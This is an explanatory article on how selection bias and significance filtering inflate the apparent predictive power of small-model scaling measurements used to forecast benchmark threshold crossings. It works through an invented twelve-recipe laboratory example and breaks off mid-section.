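# Selection Bias in Early Scaling Measurements Used to Forecast Benchmark Threshold Crossings

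## What is an early scaling measurement, and what does a threshold forecast claim?

An early scaling measurement is a number taken from small, partly trained or older AI models and used to predict how a later system will score on a test. Developers use these measurements because small training runs are cheaper than large ones. Forecasters use them to predict, before a system exists, whether it will reach some level of ability. Selection bias arises when people try many measurements, keep the one that best tracked later scores across a handful of past models, and then report its track record without accounting for the search. The chosen measurement will usually look more predictive than it is, and any probability calculated from it will also be inaccurate.

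### Benchmarks, compute and scaling laws

In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a benchmark is a standardised test of AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Training compute is the total of the computational resources that go into developing a model, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts it. People count it in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. For language models the standard estimate is

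C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it trains on. A model with 150 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰, some 44 times as much.

A scaling trend is a regular change in performance as compute, model size or data grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a trend and usually extended beyond the data. The classic scaling laws describe loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces attempts to predict large runs from smaller ones back to at least 1993. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude.

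Loss is not what most people want to know about, though, so forecasters add a second formula that turns loss into a benchmark score. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used a common version of the pair:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The second curve is S-shaped, with a floor at b, a rise around the loss L₀, and a ceiling at a + b. Together the two formulas have seven constants, which is a lot to estimate from a few small models.

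The second step is less reliable than the first. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend. More hopefully, *Small-Scale Experiments* found that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even among models with a few million parameters, though extrapolating them takes care. So a forecaster has to check whether a given benchmark has a usable trend.

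### From a small model to a probability

A threshold forecast starts with past cases in which the forecaster knows both the early measurement and the target score the later system got. Each independent case is one unit. The forecaster fits a relation to the units, such as a straight line or an S-curve, and uses it to predict a new system's target score from its early measurement.

That gives a single number, which isn't enough to work out the chance of landing above or below it. The forecaster therefore needs a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible target score. This distribution has to account for both the scatter of past cases around the fitted line and uncertainty about where the line should run. The probability of a threshold crossing is the total probability of scores at or above a level fixed in advance.

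Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a complete chain of this sort. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-curve from Elo to the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. They set the threshold at 90%, which they call arbitrary, and refitted the chain to 10,000 resampled versions of the data to get a distribution of crossing dates. With the best public tooling around the model, their central estimate was March 2026 and the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. This forecast estimates when some system will reach a fixed score, but the same kind of claim can instead estimate how likely a particular system is to reach it.

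They had chosen that chain after comparing six on 38 models in a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past data as if the later results were unknown. Their choice came second, but they preferred it to the winner because the data it needs are public for nearly all leading models.

A threshold forecast claims more than a ranking does. Magnusson and colleagues mostly wanted to know which training data to use, which only requires getting the order right. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training recipes that small models rank in the same order as large ones. Models with 150 million parameters correctly ranked about 80% of pairs for models with one billion, compared with 50% for guessing at random. An early measurement could be that accurate and still overestimate every large model's score by five points. That error wouldn't affect a choice between datasets, but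 it could give the wrong answer about whether a system will reach 65, which depends on both the level and the spread of the scores. The stated probability also has to be calibrated, so that among many events given a 20% chance, about one in five happen.

The demand for such probabilities comes partly from safety policy. Several AI companies have frontier safety frameworks, which commit them to particular protective measures if their systems reach predefined thresholds. Many of those thresholds are stated only in words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a measurable version of one, which a model would reach by causing AI progress, as measured by benchmark scores, to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. A company that expects to cross such a threshold needs time to prepare, so it is useful to forecast the crossing from small models.

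### When early scores carry little information

Small models often can't do the task at all. They score around 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and around zero on open-ended mathematics, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Delphi, a family of models trained with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Delphi's GSM8K scores stay at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOP. A standard scaling law fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score for the largest model 13 percentage points below its actual 25.9%. Adding models up to 10²² FLOP to the fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

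Their remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and fit one law that predicts performance from both scale and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for the original test. On Delphi, the forecast from the same small models came within 3 points of the actual score. That's a large improvement, though the 3-point figure is for one of three kinds of hint on one model family, and the big model already existed when they made the prediction.

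Near the top of its scale, a test stops separating good models from better ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. By the paper's index, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks show saturation. When a forecaster uses older models' scores on such a benchmark as the early measurement, a one-point lead may not reflect a real difference between models.

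A measurement can also be weak in the middle of the range. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores bunch together on some benchmarks, such as the commonsense test HellaSwag, and fluctuate on others, such as the science test ARC Challenge, where they ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of billion-parameter models. Lourie and colleagues found no visible trend on the reading test BoolQ in one collection of models, and attributed this to the models covering too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in a second collection with a wider range. A weak measurement can still line up with later scores by luck when there are only a few units to compare.

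### The statistics a reader will need

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. Heineman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.791 between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision accuracy, so r² is 0.626 and the line leaves about 37% of the variation unexplained. The typical forecasting error shrinks less, to √(1 − r²) of the original standard deviation. Here that is 0.61, so even a correlation this high removes only about two fifths of the typical error.

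A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. For a score s on n independent questions, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), so a model that gets half of 400 questions right has a standard error of 2.5 points. Correlations also have standard errors, which are large when there are few units. If an early measurement is unrelated to the target score, its correlation with that score across 12 units will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.30.

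A p-value compares a result with that scatter. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Those assumptions usually include the null hypothesis that there is no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, which with 12 units requires a correlation of at least about 0.58 in either direction.

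Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found misreadings in every group. A common one is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For forecasts from early measurements, ignoring how results were selected matters more. Greenland and colleagues stress that the p-value calculation assumes nobody picked the result for presentation because of its p-value. A forecaster who applies a significance filter, keeping only the measurements with p below 0.05, violates that assumption.

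Power is the probability that a test will be significant when a real effect of a given size exists. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 12 units has a power of roughly 15%, so it will miss the relation about six times in seven. Significant results from weak tests also overstate the effect. In the simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, tests with a power of about 20% overstated it by a factor of nearly two.

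Model selection means choosing a measurement or a curve shape after seeing how the options perform. The candidate pool is everything that someone tried or could have chosen, and in scaling research these pools are not small. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 basic statistics with 8 ways of weighting them, producing 80 candidates. Heineman and colleagues considered about 20 measures of score spread and chose the one whose signal-to-noise ratio correlated best with decision accuracy, although they report that many others gave similar results.

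Because of selection, a rule can fit old data well and still predict new data poorly. The fit shows only how well the rule describes the data used to choose it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that within a model family, a general capability score follows the logarithm of compute with r² above 0.9. It also notes that scaling studies often have only three to five models per family. With three points and no real relation, r² would exceed 0.9 about one time in five. The pattern recurs across many families, which chance would not produce, but a good fit in a single family is weak evidence.

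A held-out test is harder because it uses data that played no part in choosing or fitting the predictor. When Patel and colleagues picked the best of their 80 candidates using the scores of all 18 models on all six benchmarks, its average rank correlation with those scores was 0.62. When they picked it using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then checked it on the other two benchmarks, the correlation was 0.54. Some of the drop may have come from picking a worse predictor with less data, but 0.54 is still closer to what someone should expect on a new benchmark.

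### Twelve recipes and twenty measurements

In an invented example, a laboratory has 12 training recipes, each a particular choice of data and settings. It has trained one small model and one large model with each recipe, so it has 12 units. It has recorded 20 candidate early measurements on the small models, such as accuracy on various tests, the probability the model gives to correct answers, and loss on different kinds of text. The large models' target scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 65, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average.

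DataDecide is the closest real counterpart to the invented laboratory, with 25 recipes, 14 model sizes and 1,050 models in all. Several of its recipes are blends or filtered versions of others, so the 25 are not quite independent. We generously assume that the invented laboratory's 12 units are.

The staff correlate each of the 20 measurements with the target scores and keep the one that does best. Then a thirteenth recipe comes along. It has a small model but no large one yet, and on the chosen measurement the small model reads 2 standard deviations above average. If the relation is a straight line, the predicted target score is

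50 + r × 2 × 10 = 50 + 20r

and everything hangs on r. If the laboratory believes a correlation of 0.7 from its 12 recipes, it predicts 64, just short of the threshold. If the true correlation is 0.3, the prediction should have been 56.

We need to find out how much a search through 20 measurements on 12 recipes inflates the apparent strength of the winning measurement. We also need to know whether a measurement found that way can support a probability that the thirteenth recipe's large model will reach 65.

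## Why do measurements that pass a significance test look stronger than they are?

Suppose the staff of the invented laboratory don't search at all. Before any large model has finished training, they pick one early measurement to correlate with the target scores of their 12 recipes. The true correlation is 0.3. They will forecast with the measurement if the result is significant and drop it otherwise. This rule is enough to bias what they end up believing, even though it looks careful.

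Now imagine 1,000 laboratories doing the same thing, each with 12 recipes of its own. Their correlations vary widely by chance but average close to 0.3. About 150 laboratories get a significant result, and their correlations average about 0.68. The other 850 average about 0.22. The overestimate appears because only the 150 go on to use their measurement. Lew (2019), in *A reckless guide to P-values*, attributes it to the extra attention that people pay to significant results, not to sampling or to p-values themselves.

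### The smallest correlation that can pass

A correlation reaches p = 0.05 in a two-sided test when its size is at least

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of units and t is the cutoff from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2.23 for 12 units. The table gives this critical correlation for several sample sizes. Its last two columns assume a true correlation of 0.3 and show the power of the test and the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the estimates that pass divided by the true effect.

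| Units | Smallest significant correlation | Power if the true correlation is 0.3 | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 8% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 15% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 25% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 56% | 1.3 |

In every row except the last, the critical correlation is above 0.3. A laboratory with 20 recipes or fewer that estimated the correlation exactly right would therefore discard its result. Berner and Amrhein (2022), in *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, simulated 10,000 data sets at each of many sample sizes from 8 to 100. Even with a true correlation of 0.45, which they consider substantial for their field of evolutionary biology, any significant positive result from a sample of fewer than about 20 must be above the true value. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) states the general rule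 that whenever power is below 50%, every significant estimate is larger in size than the true effect.

The laboratory would need about 85 recipes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With DataDecide's 25 recipes, its chance would be roughly 30%.

### How far the survivors overshoot

Let b be an estimate that varies normally around the true effect β with standard error s, and suppose people keep it only if it exceeds c standard errors. For the usual 5% test, c is 1.96. The average of the estimates they keep is

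E[b | b > cs] = β + s × φ(k) / (1 − Φ(k)), where k = c − β/s

The first term, β, is the true effect, and everything after the plus sign is bias. The quantity k is the distance in standard errors from the true effect up to the cutoff. φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and 1 − Φ(k) is the area under the curve beyond k, which is the chance that an estimate passes. Dividing the height by the area gives the average amount, in standard errors, by which passing estimates exceed the true effect.

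That ratio is always positive, so the estimates that pass are always too high on average. When the true effect is far above the cutoff, almost every estimate passes and the bias is close to zero. When the true effect is far below the cutoff, only estimates with large upward errors pass, and on average they exceed the true effect by slightly more than the distance k.

Large negative estimates can also pass a two-sided test. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the matching formula for both tails. They prove that the bias decreases with the true effect and increases with the standard error and the cutoff. The exaggeration ratio depends on the effect and the standard error only through β/s, so it falls steadily as power rises. Earlier work had shown this only by simulation.

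Correlations need an extra step because they can't exceed 1 and so don't follow a bell curve. The usual solution is Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes them roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.333 for 12 units. The true correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.310 and the critical correlation of 0.576 becomes 0.657, so k is (0.657 − 0.310)/0.333, or 1.04. The bell curve's height at k is 0.232 and the area beyond it is 0.149, which is nearly all of the 15% power. Their ratio is 1.56. On the transformed scale, the average estimate that passes the test is therefore 0.310 + 0.333 × 1.56 = 0.83, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.68.

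Squaring the correlation to get explained variance makes the error look larger. A correlation of 0.68 seems to account for 46% of the variation in target scores, about five times the true share of 9%. The inflated correlation also raises the predicted score for the thirteenth recipe from 56 to nearly 64.

Keeping only significant results also makes the data look less scattered than they are. Lew simulated 100 experiments, each with five observations from a population whose mean and standard deviation were both 1. Among the significant experiments, the median estimate of the mean was 1.2 and the median standard deviation was 0.78. A sample can pass the test because its effect is large or because its scatter happens to be small. Similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, the invented laboratory's target scores seem to scatter by about 7.3 points around the fitted line, but the true figure is about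 9.5.

### Errors of magnitude and errors of sign

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) gave these mistakes the names that most people now use. They ask what would happen if someone repeated a study many times with the same design. The Type M (magnitude) error is the exaggeration ratio, and the Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. Both depend on the design and an assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that this assumption come from outside the study, because plugging in the study's own estimate adds no new information.

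At 80% power, the level medical researchers usually plan for, the calculated exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur. The ratio is about 1.4 at 50% power and rises quickly below that. Sign errors become a serious problem only when power drops below about 10%.

Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022), in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, re-examined a real experiment very close in size to the invented laboratory's. In this well-known brain-imaging experiment from 2003, 13 people played a virtual ball game in which the other players left them out. The reported correlation between their distress and activity in one brain region was 0.88, but later critics thought 0.25 was a more likely value for correlations of this kind. If the true correlation was 0.25, the experiment had a power of 13%, and only correlations stronger than 0.55 in either direction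 could pass the significance test. Those that passed would overstate the true correlation by a factor of 2.58 on average, and about 3% of them would have the wrong sign. The 0.25 is a judgement, and the exaggeration would be smaller if the true correlation were larger, but a true correlation anywhere near 0.88 would be extraordinary for a measurement this noisy.

Wrong signs are also rare in the laboratory's case, at one or two in a hundred significant results. They become common if the measurement is weaker. With a true correlation of 0.1, power falls to about 6%, about one significant result in five is negative, and the average size of the significant results is more than six times the true correlation. A developer who trusted one of those negative results would prefer slightly worse recipes.

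A large sample doesn't prevent this if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015. Known influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by 1 point or less. If the true difference were a full point, 19% of significant results from that survey would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average. The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare two language models on a test set. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that sign errors and exaggeration both increase as the test set gets smaller and as the models' true accuracies get closer together.

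Some researchers object to these measures. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that the sign error is incoherent, and that researchers can learn about inflation more simply from the critical effect size, the smallest effect that could have been significant. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens wrote with several colleagues, including Altoè, a co-author of the tutorial on the brain-imaging study, also recommends estimates adjusted for the bias. Gelman replied that the two errors are meant to help people understand what selection on significance does, and that he still recommends calculating them when designing a study.

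Both sides accept that the significance filter inflates estimates, and they disagree mostly about which number to report. One clear advantage of the critical correlation for a forecaster is that it depends only on the number of units. The exaggeration ratio requires a guess at the true correlation, and there may be little to base that guess on for a new early measurement. But the critical correlation doesn't show how far the estimates that pass the test overshoot the true value, so it seems worth calculating the ratio too, for several plausible values of the true correlation.

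### What happens to the confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. A wide interval gives the laboratory some protection against taking 0.68 too literally. With 12 units, the interval around a correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.17 to 0.90, which includes the true 0.3.

A 95% confidence interval captures the true effect in 95% of all repetitions, whether or not they are significant. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when the true effect is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero (a power of about 50% or less), the intervals around significant results capture it less than 95% of the time. Just above that threshold, they capture it slightly more than 95% of the time.

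In the laboratory's case, any sample correlation above about 0.75 produces a 95% confidence interval that excludes the true correlation of 0.3, and a fair number of the significant results are that high. Among significant results, the nominal 95% interval contains the true correlation about 82% of the time. If the true correlation were 0.1, that figure would be only about 38%.

### Exaggeration in medical trials

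The best data on how large the exaggeration is in practice come from medicine. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large library of medical reviews. Nobody knows the true effect in any one trial, but each result is a true effect plus noise of a known size, so they could subtract the noise from the overall spread of results and recover the spread of true effects relative to their standard errors.

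They estimated a median power of 13%. Most trials are designed to have 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that doctors would find worthwhile, but many treatments turn out to have a smaller effect. If a trial with median power reaches significance, it should overstate its effect by a factor of about 2.9. The laboratory's ratio is lower, at 2.3, despite similar power, mainly because a correlation can't exceed 1.

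*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) later found a smaller exaggeration in 23,551 trials from the same database. Among the significant results, the median exaggeration was a factor of 1.29, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 89% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a trial of median power seldom reaches significance, so the significant results come disproportionately from trials with more power, where the exaggeration is small. Still, a quarter of the significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 1.92 or more.

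A forecaster with a dozen recipes and a weak measurement is like the median trial, so 2.9 is the closer comparison. 1.29 would be a fair guide only if a good share of early measurements had true correlations strong enough to show up reliably in small samples. Medical trials are a conservative benchmark in one respect, because their investigators normally plan the sample size in advance, whereas people who study scaling often have to use whatever models already exist.

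### A stricter cutoff can make it worse

Requiring a smaller p-value reduces false alarms, but for any given true effect it also increases the exaggeration, because an estimate must be larger to pass. If the laboratory required p below 0.01, the critical correlation would rise from 0.58 to 0.71, power would fall to about 4%, and the average correlation that passed would be about 0.77.

Bertoldo and colleagues compared significance cutoffs for a study with 13 participants and a true correlation of 0.25. Tightening the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.001 raised the critical correlation from 0.48 to 0.80 and reduced power from 21% to 0.5%. It also raised the exaggeration ratio from 2.37 to 3.34, although sign errors fell from 4% to almost none. Corrections for testing many candidates at once tighten the cutoff, so they also increase exaggeration. *The relation between statistical power and inference in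 fMRI* reports this effect for brain scans.

The same thing happens in real data. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from one set of patients and measured how much of the variation in their symptoms brain damage explained. In samples of 360, it explained about 11%. About 37% of the samples of 30 gave significant results, and in those the damage explained 26% on average. The smallest significant value was 16%, so a sample of 30 could not reach significance without overstating the effect. According to the study, a stricter significance threshold would make this worse.

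A stricter cutoff can reduce exaggeration when some of the effects being measured are strong. Across thousands of medical trials with different true effects, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues found a median exaggeration of 1.56 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, but only 1.16 for those below 0.001. Very small p-values come mostly from trials in which the true effect is large compared with the noise, and those trials have little exaggeration at any cutoff. If all the true effects are small compared with the noise, a stricter cutoff selects the samples in which chance inflated the estimate most.

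### Must a result that passes a hard test be strong?

Small samples make significance hard to reach, but that does not mean a measurement that reaches it must be a very good one. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this inference the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger", a phrase it takes from Loken and Gelman. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, describes the same inference as treating a significant result as a lucky shot that only a really large effect could have produced.

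The objection fails because the small sample raises the threshold for significance but also increases the noise that can carry a weak measurement over it. With 12 units, significant correlations average about 0.65 in size if the measurement has no relation to the target score, about 0.68 if the true correlation is 0.3, and about 0.7 if it is 0.5. A laboratory that finds a significant correlation of 0.68 can hardly tell these cases apart from the size of the estimate, because significant results average close to that value in all three.

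The objection is partly right, because strong measurements do pass more often. The chance of a significant result is 5% with no relation, 15% with a true correlation of 0.3 and nearly 40% with 0.5. Passing is therefore some evidence of strength, but how much depends on how common strong measurements were to begin with. Suppose 100 laboratories each test one measurement, and the true correlation is 0.7 in ten of them and 0.3 in the other ninety. About 7 of the ten strong measurements will pass, along with about 14 of the ninety weak ones. The significant results will all look strong, but two thirds of them will come from weak measurements. If half of the measurements had been strong, most of the significant ones would be too, and the objection would be roughly right.

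Calculating a test's power afterwards doesn't reveal the problem if the calculation uses the inflated estimate. Vasishth and Gelman (2017), in *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability*, consider a test with a true power of 15%, the same as the laboratory's. Power calculated from a significant result of that test will be at least 50%, because if the true effect were exactly at the cutoff, a repeat of the test would pass half the time. For the laboratory, treating 0.68 as the true correlation gives an apparent power of about 70%.

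Researchers who use the same overestimate to plan their next study will make it too small. With a correlation of 0.68, 14 or 15 recipes would seem to be enough for 80% power, but about 85 are needed. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, describes this as a feedback loop in policy research, where published overestimates lead people to run studies that they believe have 80% power but that may have about 6%. He adds that the bias arises in observational studies as well as randomised experiments if people select results for being significant. Comparisons between existing AI models are usually observational.

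Some significant estimates may still be close to the truth, but Lew points out that nobody can tell which ones without already knowing the truth. He recommends repeating the experiment, because the second result hasn't been selected for significance. The repeat has to be larger than the original. If the laboratory trained another 12 pairs of models and the true correlation was 0.3, the new result would be non-significant about 85% of the time, and the staff might then discard a measurement that carries some information.

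## What happens when many candidate measurements are tried?

The invented laboratory tried 20 measurements and kept the best one. Suppose that all 20 are unrelated to the target scores and to one another. Each has a 95% chance of failing the significance test, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There is therefore about a 64% chance that at least one useless measurement passes.

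### How good the best of 20 looks

The winning correlation also tends to be large. Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, give the distribution needed to work out how large. If a measurement is unrelated to the target score and both are normally distributed, the square of their sample correlation follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters ½ and (n − 2)/2. That curve gives F(x), the chance that one useless measurement has a correlation smaller in size than x. The best of k independent measurements is smaller than x only if all k are, so

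P(best correlation < x) = F(x)^k

For 20 candidates, this equals one half when F(x) is 0.966, which with 12 units happens at x = 0.61. Half of all such searches therefore end with a correlation of at least 0.61, positive or negative. The direction hardly matters, because the staff can flip the sign of a measurement that falls as scores rise.

| Useless candidates | Chance that at least one is significant | Median best correlation, 12 units | Median best correlation, 50 units |
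|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 98% | 0.72 | 0.37 |

The best correlation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 12 units, going from 20 candidates to 80 adds only 0.11, whereas going from 12 units to 50 halves the best correlation among 20 candidates. More units shrink the correlations behind false alarms but don't make false alarms less likely, because the significance cutoff already adjusts for the number of units.

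Anyone can repeat this in a spreadsheet by filling 12 rows and 21 columns with random normal numbers, usually with the formula =NORM.S.INV(RAND()). The last column represents the target scores. Each of the other 20 columns is correlated with it, and the largest correlation is recorded, ignoring its sign. Each recalculation simulates a new laboratory. Over a few hundred recalculations, the largest correlation should exceed the critical value of 0.58 about 64% of the time and reach 0.70 about one time in five.

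A correlation of 0.61 in the favourable direction would raise the thirteenth recipe's predicted target score to about 62. If the measurement is useless, the prediction should be 50, the average, regardless of the small model's result.

### Freedman's paradox

The statistician David Freedman published the classic demonstration of this kind of selection bias in 1983. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, called the last column the outcome, and fitted a regression that predicted it from the other 50. As many researchers do with a long list of variables, he then dropped the unpromising ones (those with p-values above 0.25) and refitted the equation to the same data. The second fit appeared to show a real relationship, although every number in the table was noise. Statisticians now call this Freedman's paradox.

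Raftery (1995) repeated the experiment in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*. The first regression was unremarkable, with an overall p-value of 0.09 and 7 variables significant at the 5% level. Twenty-one variables survived the screening. In the second regression, the overall p-value was 0.00001, and 14 of the 21 variables were significant at the 5% level. Standard checks for outliers and other faults found nothing wrong.

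That was a single table of random numbers, but *Freedman's paradox* (2017), a post on Alexej's blog, reports the averages over 1,000 of them. Screening lowered the mean overall p-value from 0.50 to 0.011 and raised the mean F statistic from 1.05 to 3.28. The F statistic compares the variation that each variable explains with the variation left over:

F = (R² / k) / ((1 − R²) / (n − k))

Here k is the number of variables in the equation, n is the number of rows, and R² is the share of the variation that the equation explains. Fifty noise variables fitted to 100 rows explain about half the variation by chance, which gives an F of about 1, as expected when all the variables are noise. About 12 or 13 of them pass the screening, and these explain 31% of the variation because the screening kept the ones that happened to fit. Putting 31% and 12.5 variables into the formula gives an F of about 3.1.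 That calculation would be correct if the equation had started with only 12 or 13 variables, but these were selected from 50 because they fit the same data.

Screening raises the number of significant variables as well as their share. *p values sample size and data mining* (2018), from the blog Economics and R, reports a run with 150 rows and 100 noise variables in which 5 variables were significant at the 5% level before screening and 19 were afterwards. Resampling the data may not expose the problem. Freedman, Navidi and Peters (1988) warn in *On the Impact of Variable Selection in Fitting Regression Equations* that the bootstrap, which refits an equation to many resampled versions of the data, may not help when there are many variables.

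The invented laboratory can't run Freedman's first regression, because it has more measurements than recipes. It could do something similar by combining its measurements into one index. Suppose the staff put all 20 useless measurements on the same scale, reverse the sign of those that correlate negatively with the target scores, and average all 20. The index will typically correlate at about 0.76 with the target scores, well above the 0.61 of the best single measurement. This can happen even if no single measurement correlates strongly, because reversing the signs makes all the small chance correlations positive, so they add up in the average.

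### What belongs in the candidate pool

The staff wrote down twenty measurements, but the candidate pool is larger because forecasting from small models involves several other choices, most of which have more than one defensible answer.

| Choice | Options a forecaster might consider |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Loss, accuracy on an easier test, probability given to the correct answer |
| Metric and transformation | All-or-nothing marking or partial credit; raw scores or logarithms |
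| Checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) | The last one, the best one, an average of several |
| Models left out | Failed runs, outliers, models from a different family |
| Validation text (kept out of training and used to measure loss) | Web pages, encyclopedia articles, computer code, mathematics |
| Tasks reported | The whole benchmark, or only the tasks with a clear trend |
| Curve shape | Straight line, S-curve, power law with or without a floor |

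Two options for each of these seven choices would already make 128 possible analyses. Many would give nearly the same answer, so they don't inflate the result as much as 128 independent ones would. But a reader who sees only the final measurement and curve can't tell whether one analysis was tried or hundreds. If the laboratory's staff took their measurement from somebody else's study of the same models, the analyses tried in that study count too.

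A forecaster who never changes the measurement can still search through the variables to adjust for. Economics and R also simulated a researcher who cares about one variable, starts with 99 others in the equation, and removes them one at a time whenever doing so lowers the first variable's p-value. All 100 variables were noise. With 150 rows of data, the p-value fell below 0.01 in 94% of the simulations. In a single run with 10,000 rows, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.37. Forecasters make similar choices on a smaller scale when they decide whether to adjust for model size, amount of training data or release date.

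Published scaling studies differ in how many of these choices they disclose, and the record of what researchers actually tried needs separate treatment.

### Choices that nobody ran

Suppose the staff plot two useless measurements against the target scores, see that one plot looks more like a line, and test only that measurement's correlation. They can truthfully report a single test. But if they can reliably spot the stronger correlation by eye, their chance of a false positive is nearly 10%, the same as if they had tested both and reported the better one.

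Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that letting the data influence the choice of analysis is more common than deliberate fishing, which means running many tests and reporting the best. A researcher may run one reasonable analysis, but would have run a different and equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Such researchers often feel that warnings about multiple testing don't apply to them, because they remember doing only one test.

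Gelman and Loken argue that analyses a researcher never ran can still affect whether a p-value is valid, because p-values describe imaginary repetitions of the study with no real effect. To calculate a p-value, one has to know what the researcher would have done in each repetition. If the researcher would have switched measurements in some of them, more than 5% would have ended in a significant result. The calculation is valid if the researcher settled every choice beforehand, even when many options were open.

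Gelman and Loken discuss a study of men's arm size and views on redistributing wealth, which measured support for redistribution with a questionnaire. In the American sample, the effect of interest was not significant until the researchers removed two questions they considered unreliable. Gelman and Loken accept that removing them may have made perfect sense, but the decision still depended on the data. A forecaster who drops two noisy tasks from a benchmark average after seeing that they spoil the trend is making the same kind of decision.

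Choosing the measurement that works best can be sensible, because among several measurements of the same thing, the one that gives a significant result may well be the least noisy. Gelman and Loken, citing Humphreys and colleagues, allow that this reasoning can be correct. The mistake is to then draw conclusions from the chosen measurement as if it had been the only one tried. The laboratory's choice of the best-performing measurement can therefore be a good decision even though the measurement's correlation of 0.61 is a bad estimate.

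### Candidates that resemble one another

Real early measurements are usually correlated. Loss on web pages and loss on encyclopedia articles rise and fall together, and so do scores from two ways of marking the same test. Patel and colleagues derived their 80 candidates from 10 basic statistics, so many of the candidates must have been closely correlated.

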